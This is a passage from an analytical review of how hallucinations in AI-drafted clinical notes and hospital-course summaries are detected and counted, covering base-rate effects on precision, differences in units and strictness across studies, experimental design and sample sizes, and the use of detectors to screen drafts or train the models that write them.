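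Researchers disagree about how much a sentence may infer from the source. *CuraView* accepts long-term metformin use as weak support for diabetes. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* tells its judge to reject a diagnosis of hypertension if the conversation mentions only drugs for it. Whether a true sentence is flagged can therefore depend on the inference rule, whatever the detection method.

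Ordinary clinical phrasing also causes false alarms. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives its judge a list of acceptable changes, such as rewriting a patient's "my back hurts when I bend over" as "back pain worse with flexion", or a doctor's "lungs clear" as "no wheezes, rales, or rhonchi". A model following the *AgenticSum* prompt, which forbids clinical knowledge, would presumably flag the expanded lung findings because the doctor never ruled out those three sounds by name.

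A checker can often be wrong even with a well-defined source. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 flags on answers about heart-disease guidelines. Of these, 284 were true hallucinations and 235 were checker errors. The other 87 came from differences between sources or between versions of a guideline.

Checking each flag a second time can reduce false alarms. In *VERGE*, another round of checking raised precision from 0.764 to 0.849 and barely changed recall (0.705 to 0.702). The system sent only 1.5% of findings to a person. Hooman and colleagues worked with single notes, mostly under a page long, so the second check could cover everything. With a long record, it would need a new search, because rereading the same incomplete evidence would probably produce the same false alarm.

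### Why silence in the record proves little

A search can find nothing for true sentences as well as invented ones, so the value of an "unsupported" verdict depends on how common each case is. Let f be the share of sentences that are invented, and m the share of true sentences for which the checker finds no support. If it never finds support for an invented sentence, then

Chance that a sentence without support is invented = f / (f + (1 − f) × m)

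In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, about 0.6% of sentences were fabrications. The table compares that rate with the 10% rate in a test set where researchers fabricated the sentences deliberately. The values of m are illustrative.

| True sentences without support (m) | 0.6% of sentences invented | 10% of sentences invented |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 92% |
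| 5% | 11% | 69% |
| 20% | 3% | 36% |

If the checker finds no support for 5% of true sentences, about two thirds of its "unsupported" flags are right in the test set but only one in nine in practice. A better judge can't prevent false flags on true sentences whose evidence is missing from the record.

Records do have such gaps, as the missing bedside conversations in VeriFact-BHC showed. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) shows the reverse problem for visit notes. It used a language model to sort the facts missing from drafts from 3,000 primary-care visits. About a third of those facts, including drug doses, were in the patient's chart but not in the conversation. If a clinician added one of them to the note, a checker with only the transcript would flag a true statement.

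Models may even learn to hallucinate from gaps like these. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Llama 3.1 8B wrote discharge instructions from hospital courses. Clinicians counted its errors before and after the researchers trained it on clinician-written instructions.

| Error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported condition | 8 | 15 |
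| Unsupported procedure | 2 | 11 |
| Unsupported medication | 1 | 8 |
| Other unsupported detail | 10 | 16 |
| Contradicted fact | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 29 | 57 |

Unsupported statements more than doubled, while contradictions hardly changed. The likely reason is that the clinicians' instructions contained true information that wasn't in the hospital course. A model trained on these instructions learns to add similar details without having access to the true ones.

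One practical response is to report contradictions separately from statements for which the record has no relevant evidence. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026), which compares notes with a hospital's structured tables, instructs its judge to cite the conflicting row for a contradiction and to leave the evidence blank when the tables contain nothing relevant. A clinician can then correct the contradictions from the cited rows and decide which of the remaining flags to check with the ward or the patient.

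## Comparing results across studies

How far a clinician can trust a flag depends on how common errors are in real notes, and published estimates for model-written notes range from 1.47% to 42%. Much of that gap comes from differences in how researchers count errors. The same differences affect detector scores, so comparing F1 scores across studies reveals little.

### Sentences, claims and whole notes

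The 1.47% hallucination rate comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. The study used 25 transcripts from PriMock57, a set of mock UK primary-care consultations with actors as patients. The researchers generated 18 notes from each transcript, almost always with GPT-4, while varying the prompt and workflow. Two doctors checked every sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences and judged that 84 of these could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

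The 42% is the share of summaries with at least one hallucination in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency visits in San Francisco, each from a single clinician's note of about 800 words. Two emergency-medicine residents reviewed every summary and agreed on 94% of their hallucination judgements before discussing the rest.

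The two rates are much closer when they use the same unit. The PriMock57 notes averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of being wrong, the share of notes with at least one hallucination would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29 ≈ 35%

Of the 191 errors, 54 came from one experiment, in which GPT-4 listed the facts in the transcript before writing the note, so the errors were not independent. Treating that experiment separately lowers the estimate to about 31%. The difference between the studies therefore shrinks from 29-fold to less than 1.5-fold.

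The 1.47% rate is pooled across systems, so it isn't the error rate of any particular one. In that experiment, the fact-listing workflow produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, while one of the best prompts produced 3. The pool also appears to include 25 notes that clinicians wrote for comparison.

Reporting errors per claim can hide how many documents contain one. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint evaluating a summarising tool from Epic across seven hospitals. Software split 671 summaries into 40,452 claims and flagged 11.79% of them. That averages about 60 claims per summary, seven of them flagged, so nearly every summary would contain a flagged claim unless the flags were heavily concentrated in some summaries.

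The unit counted can also be a whole product. According to SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026), Ontario's Auditor General reported that 9 of 20 approved AI scribes fabricated information in tests with simulated consultations. That is 45% of the products, but it doesn't measure how often each one did so.

### What reviewers check against, and what they count

Williams and colleagues worked with de-identified notes, and GPT-4 sometimes filled in the redacted words. Of the 48 entries in their list of hallucinations, 15 are of this kind. Without those 15, between 27% and 33% of the summaries would contain a hallucination, instead of 42%. A hospital using its own unredacted notes wouldn't have this problem. The 15 include the most dangerous hallucination in the study, in which GPT-4 wrote that a patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine.

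Missing context also raised the rate in *One note in three*, which ran 142 recorded, mock or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure. The scribes had no patient record, so when a name was inaudible or a patient said "yesterday", they often invented a name or a calendar date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. A scribe connected to the hospital's record system might avoid many of these errors, though nobody tested that.

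How a study defines a hallucination affects its results as much as the evidence it uses. Williams and colleagues call an error a hallucination only if the correct value is absent from the source note. If the note contradicts the summary, they call the error an inaccuracy, and they found inaccuracies in only 10% of GPT-4's summaries. Under their scheme, S4 (the appendectomy) is a hallucination but S2 (aspirin 325 mg) is an inaccuracy, so S2 would not count towards the 42%.

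The Stanford pilot of model-drafted hospital courses had the opposite pattern, with factual mistakes at 20% and made-up content at 2%, according to Epocrates. TechTarget identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is newer than GPT-4 and may produce less made-up content. But the Stanford physicians reviewed drafts for their own patients during a working day, while the San Francisco residents checked every section for errors.

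In *One note in three*, by contrast, the 31.3% covers omissions and misplaced text as well as false statements. Omissions affected 15.4% of notes. The share with some other kind of failure is therefore between 15.9% and 31.3%, depending on how many notes had both.

### How strict the reviewer is

*One note in three* also measured the effect of strictness directly. Language models proposed errors, and other model calls decided which to uphold. The strict instruction was to reject a proposed error if there was any defensible reason to do so, and the lenient one was to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor. The table covers 1,295 proposed errors in a sample of 115 notes.

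| Reviewer | Instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model breaking ties | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the same model and notes, changing the instruction raises the rate from about a quarter of notes to nearly all of them. Changing the model while keeping the strict instruction doubles the rate.

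Neither instruction gives the true rate. Two clinicians reviewed 13 errors that the strict panel had rated important but rejected, mixed in with errors it had upheld. They judged all 13 genuine, which suggests that the strict count is too low. However, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown.

The strictness of the standard can also change how products rank. Under the strict standard, the share of proposed errors upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient standard, the ratio was 1.2, and the two worse scribes swapped ranks.

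*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on visit notes generated from 100 transcripts. Its first LLM judge flagged any claim that the transcript didn't state outright, which came to 35.2% of claims. The second accepted reasonable medical inferences, such as a likely peptic ulcer in a patient with burning stomach pain who takes antacids, and flagged 9.1%. Human annotators flagged 10.4%.

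The second judge also had a medical reference database and could look for support in every section of the note, so leniency may not explain the whole drop. Similar totals also don't mean that the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims. Vachhani and colleagues work for Augnito, a vendor with an interest in the lower figure, but they are right that a judge that counts reasonable inferences as errors will report a high error rate for good notes.

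Hallucination rates for physician-written notes help show how strict a study's standard is. *One note in three* cites a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of AI-written notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. By that standard, the AI's rate was 11 percentage points higher than the physicians'.

### Rates that come from software

Some published hallucination rates depend on a model's labels. In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on summaries of online consultations and radiology reports. They used a language model to label short chunks of output, roughly a sentence each, as faithful to the source or not. It labelled about 38% of the chunks from HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, as unfaithful. This rate applies to one small model and includes any labelling errors.

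The 11.79% in the Epic study came from an automated detector. Physicians checked the detector on five summaries and disagreed with 9 of its 295 verdicts, or about 3%. If that pattern held elsewhere, the true rate would be between 8.7%, if all nine were false alarms, and 14.8%, if all nine were misses. Five summaries are too few to rule out a larger error. Yesil Science describes the flagged claims as "fabricated", although a flag could also mean that the summary misreported something in the record.

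### One note counted in different ways

Suppose the five sentences about the invented patient, S1 to S5, belong to an 18-sentence hospital course whose other 13 sentences are true. S1 to S5 contain eight claims, four of them wrong: the aspirin dose, the continued warfarin, the appendectomy and the severity of the chest pain. Suppose also that each of the other 13 sentences contains three claims, and five of those 13 have support only in free-text notes.

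| What changes | How the reviewer counts | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | By sentence, against the whole record, flagging any unsupported detail | S2, S3, S4, S5 | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Unit | By claim | Four claims | 4 of 47 (9%) |
| Unit | By note | The note | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Evidence | Against diagnosis codes and drug orders only | S2, S4, S5 and five true sentences | 8 of 18 (44%) |
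| Strictness | Contradictions only | S2, S3 | 2 of 18 (11%) |

Restricting the evidence hides the error in S3, because the note about holding anticoagulation is no longer available, but it also leaves five true sentences without support. The rate doubles even though the reviewer finds one fewer real error.

### The studies side by side

The table includes three detector studies from earlier sections. The prevalence for Ye and colleagues is an assumption.

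| Study | Document | Checked against | Unit | What counts as an error | Who labelled | Prevalence | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* | Notes of mock visits | Transcript | Sentence | Anything without evidence in the transcript | Two doctors, then a senior one | 1.47% | Error rate |
| Williams and colleagues | Emergency summaries | One clinician's note | Summary | Invented content only | Two residents | 42% | Error rate |
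| *One note in three* | Visit notes from three scribes | Transcript | Note | Any important failure, including omissions | AI models | 31.3% | Error rate |
| Yesil Science (Epic tool) | Summaries of hospital records | Patient's record | Claim | Claims the detector flags | Software | 11.79% | Error rate |
| Vachhani and colleagues | Visit notes | Transcript | Claim | Literal or inference-based standard | LLM judges | 35.2% or 9.1% | Error rate |
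| Yan and colleagues | Dialogue and radiology summaries | Dialogue or report | Chunk | Unfaithful to the source | Language model | About 38% | AUC |
| Ye and colleagues | Hospital courses with injected errors | Patient graph | Sentence | Rewritten sentences | The error generator | About 40% | F1 |
| *VeriFact* | Hospital courses | Patient's notes | Sentence or claim | Anything not fully supported | Three clinicians | Low in model-written texts | Percent agreement |
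| Niu and colleagues | Everyday answers and summaries | Supplied text | Response or span | Conflicting or baseless content | Trained annotators | 43% of responses | F1 |

No two rows match in every column. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* and *One note in three* come close, because both used PriMock57 and checked notes against transcripts. On the PriMock57 consultations alone, *One note in three* found failures in 43.4% of notes, while the earlier study estimated about 31%. But the 43.4% includes omissions, and AI models, not doctors, reviewed the notes, so the figures don't show that commercial scribes in 2026 made more errors than GPT-4 did.

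Comparing only the share of notes with an omission works better. In a pilot at UC Davis Health, physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 notes that a scribe had helped them write. SmarterArticles reports 64 omissions and 41 hallucinations in total. *One note in three* puts the share of those notes with an omission at 18%, close to its own 15.4%. Both figures are per note and cover the same broad type of error. The agreement could still be a coincidence, because the pilot relied on doctors rating their own notes, while *One note in three* used a deliberately strict panel of models.

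Ye and colleagues warn that error rates from different kinds of medical text are not directly comparable. The precision and F1 from their own test are also not directly comparable with those from other studies, because the prevalence in their test is artificial.

### *CuraView*'s precision at a lower error rate

The false-alarm rate f is the share of correct sentences that a detector flags. Ye and colleagues don't report it, but it follows from recall r, precision P and prevalence p. By definition,

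P = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

so

f = r × p / (1 − p) × (1 − P) / P

These calculations assume that 40% of the test sentences contained errors, the generator's default. For the question-answer baseline, f = 0.850 × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.498 / 0.502), or about 56%. For the fine-tuned graph system, scored on all errors, f = 0.835 × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.188 / 0.812), or about 13%. Substituting r and f into the first equation with p = 0.0147 gives the precision for notes in which 1.47% of sentences are wrong.

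| Judge and evidence | False-alarm rate | Precision at 40% | Precision at 1.47% | F1 at 1.47% | False alarms per 1,000 sentences at 1.47% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Plus, questions and answers | 56% | 50.2% | 2.2% | 0.04 | 554 |
| Qwen3-Plus, retrieved passages | 52% | 51.6% | 2.3% | 0.05 | 517 |
| Qwen3-Plus, patient graph | 47% | 54.4% | 2.6% | 0.05 | 459 |
| Qwen3-14B untuned, patient graph | 12% | 80.8% | 8.6% | 0.15 | 117 |
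| Qwen3-14B fine-tuned, patient graph | 13% | 81.2% | 8.8% | 0.16 | 127 |

In an 18-sentence hospital course, the fine-tuned system would raise two or three false alarms and the question-answer baseline about ten. Each system would catch a real error once in every four or five drafts. The fine-tuned system is clearly better, but more than nine in ten of its flags would still be false alarms.

These results rest on three assumptions, the first being that 40% of the test sentences contained errors. If only 20% did, precision at an error rate of 1.47% would be about 20% for the fine-tuned system and 6% for the question-answer baseline. If half did, the figures would be 6% and 1.5%.

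The second assumption is that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same on real drafts. Recall would probably fall, because fabrications made up 43% of the natural errors in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, and the fine-tuned system seems to miss invented facts more often than contradictions. The false-alarm rate could fall too, because the test used clinicians' own sentences as the correct ones, and these lack support in the record more often than a model's sentences do.

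The third assumption is that 1.47% is a reasonable error rate for hospital courses. That rate comes from short visits with complete transcripts, and summarising a long stay may well be harder. If 10% of sentences were wrong, the fine-tuned system's precision would be about 42% and the question-answer baseline's 14%. The exact figures are uncertain, but precision would be well below the published value at any of these rates.

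The same arithmetic shows why detectors can be poor tools for measuring error rates. The share of sentences that a detector flags is

Flagged share = rp + f(1 − p)

If 1.47% of sentences were wrong, the fine-tuned system would flag about 14%, so treating every flag as an error would overstate the error rate ninefold. The system flagged 29% of the Meditron-7B sentences. If it performed as it did in the main test, solving the equation for p gives a true error rate of about 23%, which is still high but a fifth lower than the flagged rate.

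### Which measures carry over

The next table applies this calculation to several measures for the fine-tuned system. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance.

| Measure | 40% of sentences wrong | 1.47% of sentences wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Precision | 81.2% | 8.8% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Percent agreement with the labels | 86% | 87% |
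| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.14 |

Recall is the share of wrong sentences that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct sentences that it flags. Neither depends on how common wrong sentences are, so both can be compared across studies where this prevalence differs. Precision and F1 are calculated from both groups, so they change with prevalence.

Percent agreement hardly changes here, but it has the weakness noted earlier for *VeriFact*. A checker that accepts every sentence would score 98.5% at the lower rate, well above the fine-tuned system. Readers therefore can't tell from the 92.7% agreement reported for *VeriFact* whether it beats a detector with an F1 of 0.82. Kappa doesn't reward accepting every sentence, but it also depends on prevalence.

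A system's recall on one test applies to another only if the two have a similar mix of errors. Suppose the fine-tuned system catches 54% of invented facts, one of the upper estimates given earlier, and 90.9% of all other errors. If 43% of the errors were invented facts, its overall recall would be about 75% instead of 83.5%. The correct sentences in the two tests also have to be similar.

Recall and the false-alarm rate also depend on the threshold for raising a flag, which may differ between studies. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids dependence on a single threshold by plotting recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. AUC, the measure used earlier for *PlainQAFact*, is the area under this curve. Neither the curve nor its area changes with prevalence if the kinds of sentences stay the same. A precision-recall curve also covers every threshold, but it changes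 with prevalence because precision does.

Yan and colleagues report AUC for a method that measures how strongly a model's attention concentrates on particular source sentences while it writes each chunk. Diffuse attention suggests that the source doesn't support the text. The AUC was 0.77 for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and 0.59 for the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. They attribute the difference to medical training, but each model scored its own summaries, so the two figures come from different text with different errors. Two models are also too few to separate the effect of medical training from that of their other differences.

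A detector with a good AUC can still have poor precision when unfaithful text is rare. Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B's output raised the faithful share of the remaining text from 61.7% to 72.6%. By these figures, about 82% of the withheld text was unfaithful, and the method caught 43% of all unfaithful text while withholding 6% of the faithful text. If only 1.47% of the text were unfaithful, precision at the same threshold would be about 10%, while the AUC would still be 0.77.

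## Designing a fair comparison and choosing a method

To learn whether a graph helps, researchers should change only the evidence. Ye and colleagues also changed the judge, and with the same judge the graph's F1 advantage shrinks to 0.02–0.03. A fair experiment would need few new tools but more patients and labels from clinicians.

### One judge, five kinds of evidence

Every arm of this experiment uses the same model, sentences and clinician labels, and only the evidence differs. F1 over all errors can rank the arms because the prevalence of errors is the same in each.

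| Arm | What the judge receives |
|---|---|
| Whole record | Every entry made before the draft, in date order |
| Flat retrieval | The passages most similar to the sentence |
| Question-answer consistency | Questions about the sentence, with answers from the note and the record |
| Patient graph | The entities and relations closest to the sentence |
| Hand-picked evidence | The entries that a clinician considers sufficient to decide |

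Each arm runs with and without fine-tuning, which makes ten conditions. Fine-tuning requires a separate copy of the judge for each arm, trained on the same sentences with that arm's evidence, because a judge trained only on graph extracts would be at a disadvantage with passages. The graph and the passages must also come from the same source text, with the note under test removed.

| Contrast | What a difference would reveal |
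|---|---|
| Graph against flat retrieval | The effect of organising the evidence as a graph |
| Questions against flat retrieval | Whether splitting a sentence into questions helps |
| Whole record against flat retrieval | Whether a search loses more evidence than a long text hides |
| Hand-picked evidence against flat retrieval | How many errors come from the search |
| Hand-picked evidence against the labels | How many errors the judge makes with good evidence |
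| Fine-tuned against untuned, in each arm | What training adds, and whether it adds more with a graph |

The two most useful conditions to run are Qwen3-14B on retrieved passages, first untuned and then fine-tuned. They would fill the main gap in the published comparison, and they are among the conditions that need the least compute.

*Search Broadly, Seek Evidence on Both Sides, Decide Narrowly* comes closest to this design because it keeps the judge fixed. It also ran the judge with no evidence. Repeating that run in this comparison would show whether a fine-tuned judge recognises rewritten sentences by their style.

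Another test in that study removed the entries that established the right answer, to see whether each system would stop answering "supported". The proposed system never gave a false "supported" verdict in this test. The same test works for S2 (aspirin 325 mg). If a judge still reports a contradiction after the 81 mg entry is removed, it isn't using the evidence.

Each injected error also gives a pair of sentences, the original and its rewrite. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) uses similar pairs to test whether a detector can tell correct text from incorrect text or just tends to give the same answer. Under a strict version of this scoring, a detector gets a point only if it flags the rewrite and passes the original, so one that flags everything scores zero.

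### Can a model just read the whole record?

As of early December 2026, no published test appears to have had a current frontier model read a patient's whole record and judge a draft sentence by sentence. This is surprising, since the median record in VeriFact-BHC has only about 9,000 words. For longer records, *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) argues that a single call is often impossible, and otherwise costly and slow.

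The best indirect evidence comes from the question-answering test by Cahoon and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 78% of the reference facts, when it read as many recent notes as would fit. Newer models may do better. However, a model could miss evidence in the notes it was given. When asked about a patient's latest bone marrow biopsy, a model reading the recent notes contradicted itself about whether the biopsy existed, while Claude Opus 4.7 with dense search found the report. The whole-record arm therefore can't serve as an upper limit on performance, so the experiment needs hand-picked evidence.

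The cost of whole-record judging depends on how many sentences the model judges each time it reads the record. Cahoon and colleagues estimate that dense search would save $837, or 86%, on their 508 questions at Claude Opus 4.7 prices. That is roughly $1.90 a question with the long context and $0.27 with search. A checker could read the record once and judge all 18 sentences of a hospital course together for little more than $1.90. Eighteen separate searches at $0.27 would cost about $4.80, although searches that return only 50 short facts would be far cheaper. The comparison should also test whether a model judges 18 sentences at once as carefully as one at a time.

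A model can also choose what to look up. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 such systems on 750 cases from real hospital records, with questions such as whether staff had followed a protocol. The systems could answer yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous", and were right in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. Every system was more likely to give a firm answer when it should have deferred than to defer when the record settled the question. Counting only correct answers reached without a prohibited shortcut lowered accuracy by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points. A checker with the same tendency would too often call an unsupported sentence true or false.

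### How many sentences are enough?

Suppose two methods give different verdicts on 15% of the 1,103 sentences in the test by Ye and colleagues. Each verdict is either a flag or a pass, so where the methods differ, exactly one of them is right. If their accuracy is similar, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.15 / 1,103) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. This treats the sentences as independent, but sentences about one patient share a record and a graph, and a badly built graph can spoil many verdicts at once. With m sentences per patient and a correlation ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of

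1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The test has about 22 sentences per patient, so a correlation of 0.05 between sentences from the same patient roughly doubles the variance and widens the margin to 3.3 points. If 40% of the sentences contained errors, the graph's lead over retrieved passages with the same judge would also be about 3.3 points of accuracy, which is about the smallest difference the test could detect. This margin assumes that the methods differ on 15% of sentences. If they differed on 30%, it would be 4.6 points.

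To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, a test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15 × 2.05 / d²

sentences, where 2.05 is the variance factor.

| True difference in accuracy | Sentences | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 960 | 44 |
| 3 points | 2,700 | 120 |
| 2 points | 6,000 | 270 |
| 1 point | 24,000 | 1,100 |

Fifty patients are enough to detect a large advantage but not a small one. Spreading the same labelling work over 221 patients, with five sentences from each, would reduce the margin from 3.3 points to 2.5 but require building 221 graphs.

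Natural errors are harder to study because they are rare. At a rate of 1.47%, 1,103 sentences contain about 16 errors, but measuring a recall of 85% to within five points takes about 200. Clinicians could label every sentence that any arm flags and a random sample of the rest, which avoids reading every sentence. Weighting the errors in that sample would then give an estimate of how many errors no arm flagged, though a rough one if the sample contains only a few.

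### Paired tests and resampling by patient

Because all the methods judge the same sentences, a paired test can ignore the ones on which they agree. McNemar's test counts the sentences that only the first method gets right (b) and those that only the second gets right (c), and computes

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If two methods differ on 165 sentences, and the graph method is right on 95 of them and the other on 70, the result is 25²/165 = 3.79, just below the threshold. Even this overstates the evidence for a difference, because the test treats the sentences as independent when they are not.

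Resampling by patient avoids that assumption and also works for F1:

1. Draw 50 patients at random from the 50 in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all the sentences of each patient drawn.
3. Calculate F1 for both methods and subtract.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the range for the difference between two methods includes zero, the test hasn't shown which is better. *Search Broadly, Seek Evidence on Both Sides, Decide Narrowly* resampled patients 10,000 times and used paired tests with a correction that requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Its system led the best control by 26.9, 4.9 and 30.4 points on three tasks. The two larger leads were statistically significant, but the 4.9-point lead had an adjusted p-value of 1.000, so the test gave no evidence of a real difference. An experiment with ten conditions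 needs the same correction.

### What to report

Readers can interpret a detector's score only if the study reports the following.

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Prevalence | The number and share of test sentences with errors |
| Evidence | The documents available, and whether they include the note under test |
| Prompts | Full text for the judge, the question writer and the graph builder |
| Retrieval depth | Search method, number and length of passages, how far back the search goes |
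| Thresholds | The rule for raising a flag, and the data used to set it |
| Error types | Recall for each type, with counts, whether or not the detector names the type correctly |
| Labels | Clinicians' labels on natural errors, with their rate of agreement |
| Uncertainty | Intervals from resampling by patient |

On retrieval depth, Chung and colleagues set a good example with *VeriFact*.

Labelling deserves the most effort, and correct sentences need labels as much as errors do. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract 33,522 facts from 200 physician-written discharge summaries and look for each in the earlier notes. It found support for only 18.8% of these facts, compared with 65.4% and 63.5% of those in summaries written by two language models. The 18.8% is partly a result of the method, because whole summaries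 include follow-up plans and other decisions that doctors make at discharge, and a fact counted as supported only if a single chunk of the notes fully supported it. The result is still a further reason not to treat every unchanged physician sentence as correct. Having clinicians label model-written drafts avoids that assumption.

Running the detector on notes written by people is also a useful check. If it flags human and model notes equally often, its flags may have little to do with hallucination. The verifier in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* flagged unsupported critical claims in 9 of 250 reference notes, including a drug that nobody mentioned in the conversation.

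### Choosing a checker for a hospital

Hospitals choosing a checker now have to do so without results from this experiment. For short records, the obvious starting point is a strong judge that reads the whole record. For long records, dense search is a reasonable default, with extra queries for stopped or changed drugs. Database queries suit doses and lab values. A graph seems most worthwhile where the hospital already has dated, linked entries and cares about the order of events.

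How the hospital arranges the checks may matter more than which method it picks. A sensitive first screen can pass its flags to a stricter second check before anyone sees them. The next table applies invented rates to 100 notes of 18 sentences each, with 1.47% of the sentences wrong. The first screen catches 95% of errors but also flags 30% of correct sentences. The second check keeps 90% of the true flags and removes 80% of the false ones.

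| | First screen only | With second check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, of 26 | 25 | 23 |
| False alarms | 532 | 106 |
| Precision | 4.5% | 17.5% |
| Flags per note | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Review time per note | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |

The review time assumes 2.4 minutes per flag, the pace of the VeriFact-BHC clinicians, who had to find the evidence themselves. A flag that cites the right entry should take less time to review. At 13 minutes a note, checking would use most of the time drafting is supposed to save.

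The second check works this well only if it uses a new search or the whole record instead of the same passages. It handles fewer than six sentences per note, so a hospital can use a slower method for it. For example, the system in *Search Broadly, Seek Evidence on Both Sides, Decide Narrowly* used 12,800 tokens per claim, compared with 1,400 for plain text retrieval.

Ye and colleagues suggest showing contradictions (E4) immediately and queuing unsupported sentences (E3) for later review. That order makes sense because contradictions are quick to settle. But many naturally occurring errors are fabrications, so somebody has to read the queue before the note goes out. Invented drugs, diagnoses and procedures should be at the top.

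Computing costs are small compared with the cost of clinicians' time. Ye and colleagues report spending about $0.039 per patient through a commercial service, which is $39 a day for 1,000 patients. Reviewing each patient's flagged sentences for three minutes would take clinicians 50 hours a day. A hospital should therefore pay for a better judge if it removes even a few false alarms.

Privacy may narrow the choice of judge. Ye and colleagues ran their 14-billion-parameter model on a single consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, so patient data does not have to leave the hospital. Cahoon and colleagues describe a growing number of hospitals that have secure language models connected to their record systems, and these hospitals can also consider larger models. Either way, the hospital should measure false alarms on its own notes before switching the checker on.

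### Training the writer with a detector

A detector can also help correct drafts or train the model that writes them. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* tested both uses on discharge instructions written by Llama 3.1 8B. In the first, a detector marks suspect passages and the model revises them over several rounds. The second trains the model to prefer each revision to its original. Clinicians who didn't know which version they were reading counted the errors.

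| Version | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision guided by MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revision guided by a prompted language model | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Trained on MedCAT-guided revisions | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Training halved the total, but the whole reduction came from fewer unsupported statements. This may be because MedCAT links medical terms in the two texts to standard vocabularies and flags terms that the source lacks. It would flag an appendectomy that is absent from the source, but not a wrong aspirin dose, because the source also mentions aspirin. The counts are small, and the drop from 29 to 22 could easily be chance.

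A model can also avoid errors by writing less. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*. For each prompt, Llama 3.1 8B wrote eight drafts of the hospital course, and a verifier trained on the VeriFact-BHC labels checked their claims. The researchers kept a pair of drafts only if they had similar numbers of claims and one was clearly better supported. This gave 1,513 training pairs from 72 patients.

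| Share of claims judged Not Supported | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 test patients, same verifier | 10.7% | 1.9% |
| 20 test patients, GPT-4o | 11.6% | 6.4% |
| 1,000 patients from a later dataset, same verifier | 1.94% | 0.93% |
| 1,000 patients from a later dataset, GPT-4o | 11.17% | 10.22% |

After training, the model's summaries for the 20 test patients were longer and contained more supported claims, so it hadn't simply written less. Two researchers compared drafts without knowing which model had written them. On faithfulness, they preferred the trained model's drafts 56 times and the original model's 18 times, with 26 ties or other answers.

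The verifier was poor at judging single claims. Only about 29% of its most confident Not Supported flags were right, but comparing whole drafts averaged out enough of the noise to be useful. The measured improvement was much larger with the verifier that chose the training pairs than with GPT-4o. On the later dataset, errors fell by half when measured with the verifier and by less than a tenth when measured with GPT-4o. Training removes only the errors that the detector can find, so a hospital that trains a model with one detector should check the drafts with another.

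### When drafts become evidence

An error that gets past the checker enters the record, where later models will read it. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) studied the effects using 300 hospital admissions from before language models wrote notes. The researchers inserted model-written summaries of earlier notes until these made up 5% to 50% of each record. Seven models then wrote hospital courses from the altered records. For comparison, the researchers inserted copied human text or standard template text of the same length in the same places.

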